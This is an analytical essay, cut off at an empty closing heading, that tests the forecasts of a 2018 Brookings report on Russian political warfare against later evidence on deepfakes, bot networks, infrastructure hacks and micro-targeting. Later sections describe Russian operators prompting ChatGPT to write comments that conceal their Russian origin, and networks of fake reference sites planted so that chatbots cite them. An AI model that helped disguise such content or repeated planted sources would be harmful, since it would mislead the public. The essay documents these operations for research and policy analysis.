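# "The Future of Political Warfare" (Brookings, 2018) by Alina Polyakova and Spencer Boyer: its forecasts, its advice and what followed

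## What is the report, and how did it describe Russia's methods?

*The Future of Political Warfare* is a policy paper about Russian influence operations, which are organised and often disguised efforts to shift opinion or behaviour in another country. Alina Polyakova and Spencer P. Boyer wrote it for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which published it in March 2018. They argued that the methods Russia had used around the 2016 US election were already going out of date. They thought artificial intelligence and personal data would soon make the successors to those methods cheaper, harder to detect and more effective, and they wanted American and European governments to prepare together.

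*The future of political warfare* was, according to its Brookings page, the fourth paper in the Brookings – Robert Bosch Foundation Transatlantic Initiative, a programme meant to revive cooperation between the United States and Europe. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, paid for it.

Polyakova is a sociologist who had written a book on Europe's far-right parties and directed research on Europe and Eurasia at the Atlantic Council, another think tank. She later left Brookings for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), where she is president and chief executive, according to CEPA's profile *Alina Polyakova*. Boyer was a deputy assistant secretary of state from 2009 to 2011 and the national intelligence officer for Europe, the US intelligence community's senior analyst on the continent, from 2014 to 2017. He later ran European and NATO policy at the Pentagon under President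 Biden for nearly three years, until December 2023, according to Georgetown University's profile *Spencer Boyer*. He is now a senior adviser at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, according to DGA Group's page *Spencer Boyer*.

Polyakova and Boyer use "political warfare" to mean hostile action short of armed force that aims to weaken another country's politics, such as disinformation (false or misleading information spread on purpose), hacking and support for friendly parties. They call Russia's version "active measures," a Soviet term for mostly covert operations to influence foreign politics.

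### From ballot stuffing to malware

The paper opens with two Ukrainian presidential elections. In 2004 Viktor Yushchenko, a pro-Western independent, ran against the Russian-backed prime minister, Viktor Yanukovych. Yushchenko was poisoned before the vote and left disfigured. Masked men harassed opposition supporters at some polling stations, and votes for Yanukovych were cast in the names of dead people. The fraud was so obvious that it set off mass protests, which forced another round that Yushchenko won.

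In 2014, hackers linked to Russia broke into Ukraine's central election commission, deleted key files and planted malware that would have shown a win for Right Sector, a fringe ultranationalist party. Government experts found the malware less than an hour before the results were due. Russian state media announced the fake result anyway, though Right Sector had won less than 1 percent of the vote.

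Polyakova and Boyer take the contrast between the 2004 and 2014 elections to show that Russian methods moved over the decade from overt to covert and from physical to digital. They concede that the new tools, though cheaper, faster and easier to deny, were also less precise and gave ambiguous results. Two elections are weak evidence of a trend, and these two differ less than the paper suggests, since the mysterious poisoning in 2004 was hardly overt and both attempts failed. The 2014 attempt did cost less, and it could be made from a distance, without anyone present at a polling station.

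### The toolkit

The authors sort Russia's methods into disinformation, political networks, and cyberattacks that supply disinformation with material.

Polyakova and Boyer distinguish openly Russian sources of disinformation, such as the state broadcasters RT and Sputnik, from covert social media accounts. The covert accounts include bots, which are automated, and trolls, which in their usage are fake accounts run by people. Their best-known European example, the "Lisa" case of January 2016, involved no advanced technology. After a 13-year-old Russian-German girl went missing for 30 hours, Channel One, a Russian state channel that broadcasts into Germany, reported that migrants had sexually assaulted her. German police soon established that the story was false, and the girl admitted that she had been with friends. By then RT and Sputnik had picked it up, social media users had spread it widely,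 and people had demonstrated against immigrants and Chancellor Angela Merkel. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, kept promoting the story after the police debunked it.

Political networks are the parties and politicians abroad who take Moscow's side. The report's example is the National Front, the French far-right party, which received a Russian loan of about $9.8 million in 2014. Its leader, Marine Le Pen, asked for another $29 million in 2017. Polyakova and Boyer name eleven other European parties, some with formal agreements with Putin's party and some whose leaders only said friendly things about him. They describe the National Front loan as the only known case of Russian money backing a far-right party in Europe, so Moscow may have gained the other parties' sympathy without paying for it.

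The paper's example of a cyberattack is the hack of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party. One group of hackers, which the paper ties to Russia's security service, the FSB, got into the DNC's network in July 2015. Another, tied to the military intelligence agency, the GRU, followed in March 2016. Damaging emails then became public before the presidential election. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, had published an account in *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), noting that the material released through WikiLeaks contained no evident forgeries. The paper goes on to warn about fabricated evidence, but this operation, the most famous it describes, used real documents.

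Polyakova and Boyer describe the actors behind Russia's political warfare as an "ecosystem" of intelligence agencies, media organisations, oligarchs, private companies, civil society groups, cyber criminals, and politicians inside and outside Russia. They chose the word because these actors reinforce one another without always coordinating. Some take orders from the Kremlin, while others follow their own political agenda and, in their view, end up serving the same purpose. This account is probably more realistic than one with a single command centre. But if an actor can belong to the ecosystem without any direction from Moscow, it is hard to say what evidence would show that a given party or website does not belong.

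Polyakova and Boyer considered this toolkit "yesterday's game" because the tools were still fairly basic and defenders were catching up. Platforms could find bots once they knew what to look for: many accounts became active at once and posted repetitive text on a schedule, faster than a human could type. Polyakova and Boyer expected attackers to change methods as platforms found more bots and better technology got cheaper. They forecast four threats within three to five years: automated propaganda that passes for human, the exploitation of personal data, fabricated audio and video, and cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids.

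### Two claims that the documents contradict

In a passage on deterrence, Polyakova and Boyer urge Western leaders to say openly who is behind an attack. They give the American intelligence assessment of January 2017 as a bad example, saying it "stopped short of laying the blame explicitly on President Putin".

The key judgments in the ODNI document include the finding that Putin "ordered an influence campaign in 2016 aimed at the US presidential election". The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all held this with high confidence, and the main text has a section headed "Putin Ordered Campaign To Influence US Election". *U.S. Intel Report* (2017), a Reuters story in Fortune, led with Putin's order on the day the document was released. Eleven days later, *Russia and the U.S. Presidential Election* (Theohary and Welt, 2017) repeated the finding for Congress.

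How the mistake got in is hard to say. In their introduction the authors quote the assessment on Russia's goals, and the sentence they quote comes directly after the one about Putin's order. Boyer had been the senior Europe analyst for the office that released it. (The NSA did have only moderate confidence in a separate judgment, that Putin aspired to help Donald Trump's chances. Perhaps the two got mixed up.)

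The error matters because Polyakova and Boyer contrast American reticence with German candour. Germany's domestic intelligence chief publicly warned the Kremlin in May 2017, months before the federal election, and they think such warnings probably helped persuade Moscow not to leak what it had stolen from the German parliament. The American agencies in fact seem just as candid about Putin, but they named him two months after the US election, and the incoming president went on to question the scope of Russian activities. The report's advice that warnings should come from the highest level of government still fits, since the American warning came late and lacked political backing. But the correction also creates a difficulty for the report, because naming Putin did not stop the Russia-linked operation against Emmanuel Macron in France, which by its own account came in April and May 2017, months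 after the American agencies had blamed him.

Polyakova and Boyer's other claim is that Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, mined personal data to micro-target voters in both the 2016 US election and Britain's Brexit referendum. The sentence making this claim has no citation. Micro-targeting means using data about individuals or small groups to choose who sees a message and what it says.

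Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, whose office enforces data protection law, had opened an investigation in 2017. Her staff examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In her closing letter to Parliament, ICO (2020), she concluded that Cambridge Analytica and its parent, SCL, took no part in the referendum campaign beyond early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party (UKIP). This is slightly at odds with an annex to the letter, according to which Cambridge Analytica appeared to do limited work on UKIP's membership data for Leave.EU, a pro-Brexit group. The annex is firmer that nobody could have used the Facebook data that made the firm notorious in the referendum, because the records shared with the firm by Aleksandr Kogan, the Cambridge academic who collected the data, were of American voters.

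Denham was also cautious about the American half of the claim. She thought the data was likely meant for targeted political advertising, but her investigators could not determine which parts of any campaign had used Kogan's records. They found that the company used mostly ordinary methods, built on free software libraries, and that its own staff doubted its publicity. The company had boasted of having more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, but Denham thought this may have been an exaggeration.

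*Outside the system* (Byline Times, 2020), by a former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that had pressed for answers, called the letter limited in scope because it replied to specific questions and left aside newer evidence about data targeting. The letter also leaves open how closely SCL was tied to AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that placed Facebook advertising for Vote Leave, the main pro-Brexit campaign. ICO investigators found signs of a very close relationship between the two companies, but AggregateIQ has always denied being more than a software supplier.

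Denham wrote the letter in 2020, so Polyakova and Boyer could not have read it in 2018, and this fault is milder than the one about Putin. It undermines their Brexit example and makes Cambridge Analytica seem somewhat less dangerous than they suggested. Their broader point, that political manipulators can use commercial data tools, holds up rather well. Vote Leave gave personal data to AggregateIQ, which used Facebook's standard features to find similar people. A foreign propagandist could buy the same service, and the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election, did buy Facebook advertisements.

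### Is the West the main target, and are the tools changing?

Two papers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, disagree with larger parts of the report's account. Wilde and Sherman (2023), in *No Water's Edge*, argue that the Kremlin's information war is primarily about the regime's survival at home. In Russian doctrine, "information security" covers undesirable content and the state's hold on public opinion as well as computer security. Soviet and Russian leaders have long assumed that dissent at home must be a foreign plot, so on this view they attack abroad partly because they believe they are already under attack.

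The history of the Internet Research Agency fits this account. Wilde and Sherman write that Putin's associate Yevgeniy Prigozhin was funding the operation by 2013 to disrupt opposition bloggers inside Russia, and that it targeted Ukraine, NATO and the United States only later. In the ODNI assessment, analysts also thought Putin most likely wanted to discredit Hillary Clinton in part because he had blamed her since 2011 for inciting mass protests against him.

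Polyakova and Boyer instead describe a strategy to weaken Western institutions, practised in Eastern Europe and then turned on the West. Their report contains part of a reply to Wilde and Sherman. Its "ecosystem" of loosely coordinated actors is close to Wilde and Sherman's own account of rival agencies running overlapping operations, and a false story has the same effect on a German viewer whatever the Kremlin's motive for spreading it. Motive matters for deterrence, however. Polyakova and Boyer want more covert operations to identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, but Wilde and Sherman warn that Moscow will take covert activity as confirmation of the plot it already believes in, an objection the 2018 report does not answer.

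In the other Carnegie paper, *New Tools, Old Tricks*, Weiss (2021) challenges the phrase "yesterday's game". He found that Russia's toolkit "has not evolved all that much". Around the 2020 US election, he wrote, Russian techniques had more in common with the Communist International of the 1920s than with AI or deepfakes (audio, video or images made or altered with AI to show someone saying or doing something they did not). His main example is Andrii Derkach, a Ukrainian politician tied to Russian intelligence, who leaked recordings of Joe Biden's calls with Ukraine's president. Trump's circle eagerly promoted the recordings. As of April 2021, Weiss saw no sign of Russia using AI at scale in its influence campaigns, which he attributed to simple methods reaching their audience well enough. He quotes the researcher Tim Hwang, who argued that a propagandist doesn't need an elaborate fake video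 when an old picture with a misleading caption will do. Polyakova and Boyer cite an earlier paper by Hwang to support their forecast that the tools would become more advanced.

The disagreement is about how exposure affects attackers. Polyakova and Boyer assumed that once defenders exposed and countered a method, attackers would have to develop a better, more covert one. In Weiss's view, Russian operators were often blatant and hardly minded being caught, and their leaders seemed to think that even bad publicity confirmed Russia's standing as a global power. Attackers who think this way have much less reason to improve their methods.

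Polyakova and Boyer gave their forecast three to five years to come true, and Weiss was writing at the early end of that range. They also expected "Russia or others" to take up the new technology, so slow adoption by Russia alone would not prove them wrong. Weiss wrote that if AI tools spread widely enough, Russia could still become a "fast follower" that applied them aggressively without having invented any of them.

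## Did the predicted fakes, automated accounts and infrastructure attacks arrive?

Polyakova and Boyer expected their forecasts to come true in three to five years, between March 2021 and March 2023, and thought it might happen even sooner. They were right throughout about where the technology was heading, but mostly expected it too early. The Russian fakes and fake accounts that did appear were much cruder than they had imagined.

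### Fake audio and video

Polyakova and Boyer warned that telling real recordings from false ones "may be impossible in the very near term". They had in mind Face2Face, which German and American researchers presented in 2016, and Lyrebird, a commercial program. Face2Face mapped one person's expressions onto another person's face in an existing video. Lyrebird copied a voice from one minute of audio, and any politician has at least that much available in public.

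Polyakova and Boyer also expected fakes to spread too quickly for fact-checkers to keep up. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had described Russian propaganda as a "firehose of falsehood": fast, repetitive, high in volume and spread through many channels. Fact-checkers could still cope in 2018 by showing that a photograph was doctored or that a video came from some other event. Polyakova and Boyer pictured thousands of bots and trolls spreading a fake video of a leader insulting the country's own citizens, with targeted advertisements showing it to the people most likely to be offended. By the time officials had debunked it, new fakes would be spreading.

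Could software catch the fakes instead? Meserole and Polyakova, in *The West is ill-prepared for the wave of "deep fakes"*, an article of May 2018, argued that it could not do so alone. Their main example was the generative adversarial network, which consists of two programs trained against each other. A generator G turns random noise z into an image G(z). A discriminator D looks at an image and estimates the probability that it is real. Training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, the quantity

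E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image and E means the average. D does well by scoring real images near 1 and fakes near 0. Whenever D picks up on a flaw, such as wrong lighting, the next adjustments to G tend to remove it. In the ideal end state D can only give every image a probability of one half. A forger can also put somebody else's detector in D's place, so anyone who publishes a good detector is handing forgers a training tool.

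This is a real problem for detectors, but a more limited one than it seems. The generator is trained to beat one particular detector, and a different one may still catch its fakes, particularly if the forger has no access to it. Many fakes are also made without training against a detector. FakeApp, which Meserole and Polyakova name, worked by compressing and rebuilding faces, and the diffusion models behind most later image generators do not need a detector either.

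Detectors did poorly anyway. When Facebook ran a public detection contest in 2020, the winning program was right about 65 percent of the time on videos it had not seen, where guessing would have scored about 50. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) found that openly available detectors did far worse on fakes that had circulated in 2024 than on older test sets. This is probably because a detector learns the quirks of the fakes in its training data, and fakes from the next generator have different quirks. So Meserole and Polyakova's advice not to rely on algorithms alone was good, though partly for a reason they didn't give.

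People are not much better. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played listeners real voices and AI copies. Asked whether two recordings came from the same person, listeners accepted a copy as the real speaker about 80 percent of the time. Asked whether a single voice was real or generated, they recognised the generated ones only about 60 percent of the time. For short voice clips, then, the 2018 warning had come close to being true by 2025, two years after the window closed. (Listeners in an experiment have only the sound to go on. A voter can also ask who posted a clip and whether anyone else is reporting it.)

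The best-known wartime fake appeared within the forecast period, in March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hackers put a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website that appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Polyakova and Boyer had predicted almost exactly this kind of fake, but the head did not fit the body and the voice was wrong. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might come, and Zelensky debunked it the same day with a video of his own. Nobody has publicly established who made the fake, though it plainly served Russia.

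By the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, there was much better evidence of Russia using deepfakes. In early September Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warned of videos in which AI copies of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urged people not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Bot Blocker blamed a Russian network known as Matryoshka, which posted the videos on X under the logos of real news outlets. Meduza also says in its headline that American intelligence holds Russia responsible, a slightly stronger claim than it makes in the article. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, Democratic members of the congressional intelligence committees, had seen a classified report and said that Moscow was using AI to spread disinformation about candidates, but in Meduza's account neither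 mentioned the celebrities.

Several research groups separately identified a second Russian operation, Storm-1516. On 20 October a month-old X account with few followers posted two videos making a baseless accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), fifteen bots shared the post at once. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings, one of which had advertised for paid partnerships, posted one of the videos themselves, and other accounts pasted it into replies to politicians and journalists. By late the next day, X had suspended two of the accounts, and the other two large ones had deleted their posts.

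Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who has tracked such campaigns for years, told NPR that Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to give them different faces. Polyakova and Boyer had not quite foreseen this use of the technology. They worried about fakes of famous people, who, unlike invented witnesses, can issue denials and appear in genuine footage that viewers can use for comparison. The Russian groups also impersonate politicians, and Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found that they had used AI-generated audio in elections in 2026. But the staging, the bots and the hired influencers seem to matter at least as much as the quality of the fake.

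The audience figures may be inflated. One of the two videos drew about 857,000 views in a day, according to an analysis cited by NPR. But in reporting summarised by Meduza, Bloomberg found that Russian bots were inflating such numbers. A clip might reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then stop gaining them, with hardly any likes or reposts.

American campaigns also used AI, and far more openly. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that, by one count, campaigns and their allies had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the same midterms. Many of the ads were not deceptive, but Polyakova and Boyer had written about fakes almost entirely as a weapon of hostile foreigners.

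### Automated accounts

Polyakova and Boyer expected that AI would soon rid bots of the synchronised timing, repetition and inhuman speed that gave them away. Programs would write original material and converse sensibly within limits. They thought the period when people could still be told from machines was already ending.

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, remove one sign of automation, which is repeated wording. A model picks each word from a range of likely ones, usually with some randomness, so a thousand requests for the same message can produce a thousand differently worded posts. It also writes fluent English or German for an operator who can't. But the timing and speed of posts depend on the posting software, so better writing doesn't hide them. Operators could already randomise posting times in 2018 without AI.

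Russian operators were still giving themselves away like this in October 2026. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes more than 50 fake personas on X that posted in three synchronised waves between 7 and 9 October, in bursts timed to the second. Alethea, which sells threat monitoring, attributed them to Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for cloning news websites. Over 1,000 other accounts, most created in bulk on a single day, then spread the posts. Each posted only about once every 14 minutes, a rate a person could easily match, but together they produced about 80 posts a minute. They quoted the original posts without adding any words, so that keyword searches would miss them. The campaign used methods that don't require a language model, and it produced an estimated 150,000 reposts but little authentic engagement. By 10 October, X's suspensions had removed about three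 quarters of the reposts.

Russian operators had begun to experiment with AI earlier. In 2020 Graphika reported that people linked to the Internet Research Agency had used computer-generated faces for the fictitious editors of a website called Peace Data. Convincing AI-generated text came later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the forecast's window closed. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, says the company had been reporting on misuse of its models for two and a half years. The documented Russian use came after the window had closed.

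A case from August 2026 comes fairly close to what Polyakova and Boyer had in mind. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how operators who prompted ChatGPT in Russian had it write comments for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They told it to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. Some of the comments replied to real Substack users. Most of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed research body in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably. One operator also wrote posts in German against Ukraine, the EU and the German government.

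The rest of the operation used older methods. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The site listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, but none of them had heard of the institute, according to the council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. A reference to Germany's "Svetofor coalition" showed that text had been machine-translated from Russian, in which *svetofor* means traffic light. Most of the social media posts drew few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

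The Russian operation that OpenAI rated as its most serious used AI even less for propaganda. It was active in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI put it in the fifth of six categories for how far an operation spreads, and had not disrupted one at that level before. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. Local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced much of the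 other material. OpenAI compared the operation to influence operations of "the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

These cases are a biased sample, because OpenAI can see only how its own models are used and can report only the operators it catches. If Polyakova and Boyer were right that the best fake accounts would become undetectable, those accounts would be missing from OpenAI's reports. The cases are therefore evidence that many operators remain easy to catch, but not that all of them do.

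Leaked files partly avoid this problem because they show what the operators did, whether or not a platform noticed. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, drew on hacked correspondence between Russia's Presidential Administration and the Agency for Social Design (also called the Social Design Agency), the Moscow contractor behind Doppelgänger. The administration set up the team in 2022, and it has hundreds of members. Its designers make deepfakes, and its political strategists use AI to work out which issues are most sensitive in each country. Polyakova and Boyer had also expected AI to be used to identify sensitive issues, but for individuals rather than whole countries.

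Lyndell judges that the team has had more failures than successes. One success in the files was a story from late 2023 that Zelensky had bought yachts, which JD Vance, then a senator, repeated on a podcast. The story needed only a fake news site and forged documents attributed to a yacht brokers' association. The agency kept the reposts in a folder intended for its client, the Presidential Administration, so it had a strong incentive to overstate its role.

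### Borrowed tools

In *Weapons of the weak* (Brookings, November 2018), Polyakova was more specific about Russia. She argued that it lacked the money and people to invent the new technology and would instead turn other people's commercial products into weapons, as it had in 2016. By one estimate, Russia spent about $12.5 million a year on AI research, while the US Defense Department spent $7.4 billion on unclassified research in AI and related fields.

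She was right about this, and it is probably the best forecast discussed here. The operators in OpenAI's cases used virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, to reach an American product from Russia. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes another Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that used other firms' AI tools to make videos for YouTube.

The evidence that Russian operators use Chinese tools is weaker. Vlahčević Lisinski (2026) writes in *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* that OpenAI had found Russian-linked actors using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, in influence campaigns. Her article for CEPA, the think tank that Polyakova now runs, cites OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The summary of that document describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for "other models",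 which it does not name. Russian operators may well use DeepSeek, which is cheap and easy to get, but the summary is weak support for the claim. Whether they use it matters little for Polyakova's argument, since a Chinese commercial model is as much a borrowed tool as an American one.

### Propaganda for chatbots to repeat

Polyakova and Boyer thought of AI as a tool that propagandists would use on people. They did not foresee that people would ask AI systems questions and that propagandists would then try to influence the answers.

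Planted pages can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. A chatbot that searches the web may retrieve a planted page and cite it, or a developer may collect planted pages along with other text used to train the next model. The Agency for Social Design appears to have planned for both. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked papers on Project 2026, a scheme that went beyond planting stories on social media. It included networks of fake Wikipedia-style reference sites aimed at search engines and chatbots, according to *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

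Alethea found Doppelgänger's fake articles in Google's index and warned that chatbots, especially Grok, might cite them. In Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), researchers say that chatbots do cite such material. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, collected 416 answers from four chatbots. About 8 percent referred to Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, and 5 percent repeated disinformation. Both happened mostly on narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered, so the researchers suspected a shortage of good sources more than successful manipulation.

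### Attacks on infrastructure

Polyakova and Boyer wrote that a "massive and debilitating attack" on infrastructure in Western Europe and the United States was "inevitable". They based this on Ukraine, where hackers cut off power to 230,000 people in December 2015. They expected an attack like WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that spread with the help of a leaked American intelligence tool and crippled hospitals.

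Criminals came closest to carrying out the predicted attacks on infrastructure. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its main pipeline for five days. The pipeline carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The FBI blamed a group called DarkSide. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, though the criminals were probably in Russia.

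Russia's clearest infrastructure attack during the forecast period was aimed at Ukraine. About an hour before the invasion of February 2022, hackers disabled modems on a satellite network run by Viasat, an American company. The damage spread across Europe and cut the remote connection to about 5,800 German wind turbines, though they kept running. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia that May.

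The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 more closely matched the type of attack forecast, but came almost three years late. Hackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, linked the hackers' servers to a group that American officials tie to the FSB, while the security company ESET suspected Sandworm, the military intelligence unit blamed for the Ukrainian blackout. The attack destroyed equipment settings and cut communications but did not interrupt power or heating.

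## Did personal data and AI make propaganda more persuasive?

In their remaining forecast, Polyakova and Boyer expected AI to study the personal data people share online, send them "deeply personalized messaging" and play on their emotions better than any human could. This forecast is harder to check than the others, such as the one about deepfakes, because a post can reach millions of people without changing what any of them think or do.

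### From personal data to a reaction

In Polyakova and Boyer's account, AI uses personal information from platforms and data brokers, companies that collect and sell such information, to work out what each person likes, believes and feels. A propagandist then fits a message to the person, who reacts as intended. In their example, young unemployed white men in Germany who are likely to vote for a far-right party see posts accusing Syrian refugees of exploiting the welfare system or harassing German women. The posts then call on them to take "undefined action".

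Polyakova and Boyer support their claim about data collection well. They cite the US Federal Trade Commission, which found in 2014 that some companies held as many as 3,000 pieces of information on a single consumer. They also note that Facebook's emoticon reactions, introduced in 2016, reveal which posts make a user happy, sad or angry. Their evidence for tailored messages is weaker. They point to the Russian advertisements of 2016, which used Facebook's ordinary tools to find users with matching beliefs. This shows that the advertisers chose an audience, but not that AI wrote messages for individuals. Polyakova and Boyer give no evidence of how people react to such messages. They write that campaigns like the German one are "already happening", but without a footnote. The men in that example already lean towards the far right, so success would have to show in their actions, which Polyakova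 and Boyer don't describe.

The report relies on a paper by Wang and Kosinski (2018) about guessing sexual orientation from photographs of faces to show that AI can infer private traits, but it misstates the paper's results. Polyakova and Boyer write that the system predicted a person's sexual orientation with 90 percent accuracy from one photograph. Wang and Kosinski reported 81 percent for men and 71 percent for women from one photograph. They reached 91 percent only for men, using five photographs of each.

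"Accuracy" here means how often the program gives the higher score to the gay man when it compares a gay man and a straight man chosen at random. Picking gay men out of a crowd is much harder, because most men are straight. Wang and Kosinski simulated a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, using five photographs of each. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay. Even if the program always guessed correctly, a propagandist would still not know what to say to each man.

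Polyakova and Boyer could have cited better evidence, such as *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), in which Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. Advertisements matched to the personality suggested by users' "likes" drew up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched ones. Critics replied that Facebook's software helps decide who sees an advertisement, so the groups may have differed in more than personality. Buying cosmetics is also very different from changing one's politics.

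### What did $100,000 buy?

Polyakova and Boyer write that Russian content reached 150 million Facebook and Instagram users for only $100,000. But that money bought advertisements, which most of those users never saw.

In testimony in October 2017, Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, estimated that 11.4 million people saw the advertisements, according to The Week's *Facebook now estimates that Russian trolls reached more than half of U.S. users during 2016 election* (2017). Unpaid posts by the Internet Research Agency (IRA) reached 29 million people directly, and as many as 126 million when sharing is included. The IRA published about 80,000 of these posts on 120 pages between January 2015 and August 2017, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS. The rest of the 150 million is an estimate for Instagram.

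Unpaid posts still cost money, because someone has to write them. Polyakova's written testimony to the Senate, *The Global Engagement Center* (2020), put the IRA's 2016 budget at $1.25 million a month for all its projects. The American department had 80 to 90 people, about a tenth of the staff. If it also used a tenth of the money, it would have cost about $4 million over the 32 months that Facebook examined.

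| What the calculation counts | Cost | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 report's figures | $100,000 | 150 million | 0.07 cents |
| Advertisements only | $100,000 | 11.4 million | 0.9 cents |
| Unpaid posts, with a tenth of the IRA's budget | $4 million | 126 million | 3 cents |
| Unpaid posts, with the whole IRA budget | $40 million | 126 million | 32 cents |

The last two rows are rough estimates and probably too high, since the IRA had far fewer employees in early 2015. Three cents is still very cheap, though almost fifty times what the report implied. Polyakova told the Senate that advertising was a relatively small part of the operation.

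The correction matters more for the argument about micro-targeting, because Polyakova and Boyer use the 150 million figure to show what personal data can do for a propagandist, and at most 8 percent of those people saw the advertisements. The great majority came across a post through a page they followed or something a friend had shared. "Reached" is also a weak measure, because Facebook counted anyone whose feed might have contained a single IRA post. Stretch said such posts made up about one in 23,000 items in American feeds.

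### Did the Russian posts change anyone's mind?

For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans more than once during 2016 and matched their answers to posts from the accounts each person followed. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to the Russian accounts, and most of the exposure was among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. American news media and politicians supplied far more posts than the Russian accounts did. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

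Bail and colleagues (2020) had found something similar among 1,239 American Twitter users in late 2017. Over a month, those who interacted with IRA accounts did not change noticeably on any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour.

Both studies are observational and cover only Twitter, whereas the IRA also had a very large audience on Facebook and Instagram. But they are much better evidence of the propaganda's effects than the number of feeds it appeared in, and they show no sign of the powerful operation that the 2018 report describes.

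### How much do personal details add?

The IRA had no chatbots, so its record can't show how AI would use personal data. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly. In more than 91,000 conversations, 19 language models tried to persuade adults in Britain on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers gave some models information about the person, such as an initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained some on data that included age, gender and party.

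Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no more than 1 point with any method. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked much better, raising the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. Extra training for persuasion raised the shift from a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A propagandist would therefore do better to spend money on training a model than on buying voter data.

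This experiment doesn't quite rule out the forecast. The models had a few survey answers, but no browsing histories or records of what made people angry. A chatbot can also adapt to what someone tells it during the conversation, so even the "unpersonalised" versions were personal to some extent. But when Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of persuasive AI, they too found that micro-targeting didn't have much more effect than one generic message. They found the same for interaction, which conflicts with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word text.

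The evidence for choosing which ready-made message each group sees is somewhat stronger. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin and colleagues, 2023) found that this approach was at least 70 percent more persuasive than other strategies in one experiment, though mainly on one of the two issues tested. Matching messages to more than one characteristic added nothing. If that holds generally, a single fact about a voter is about as useful for persuasion as the detailed profiles that worried Polyakova and Boyer.

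AI can also make writing cheaper for propagandists. *Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, the fake news site that ran the story about Zelensky's yachts. In September 2023, the site started using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other outlets. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. Something else may have changed at the site at the same time, but the result fits the 2018 forecast that propaganda would become cheaper and doesn't support the forecast that it would become more persuasive.

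### Open argument and covert influence

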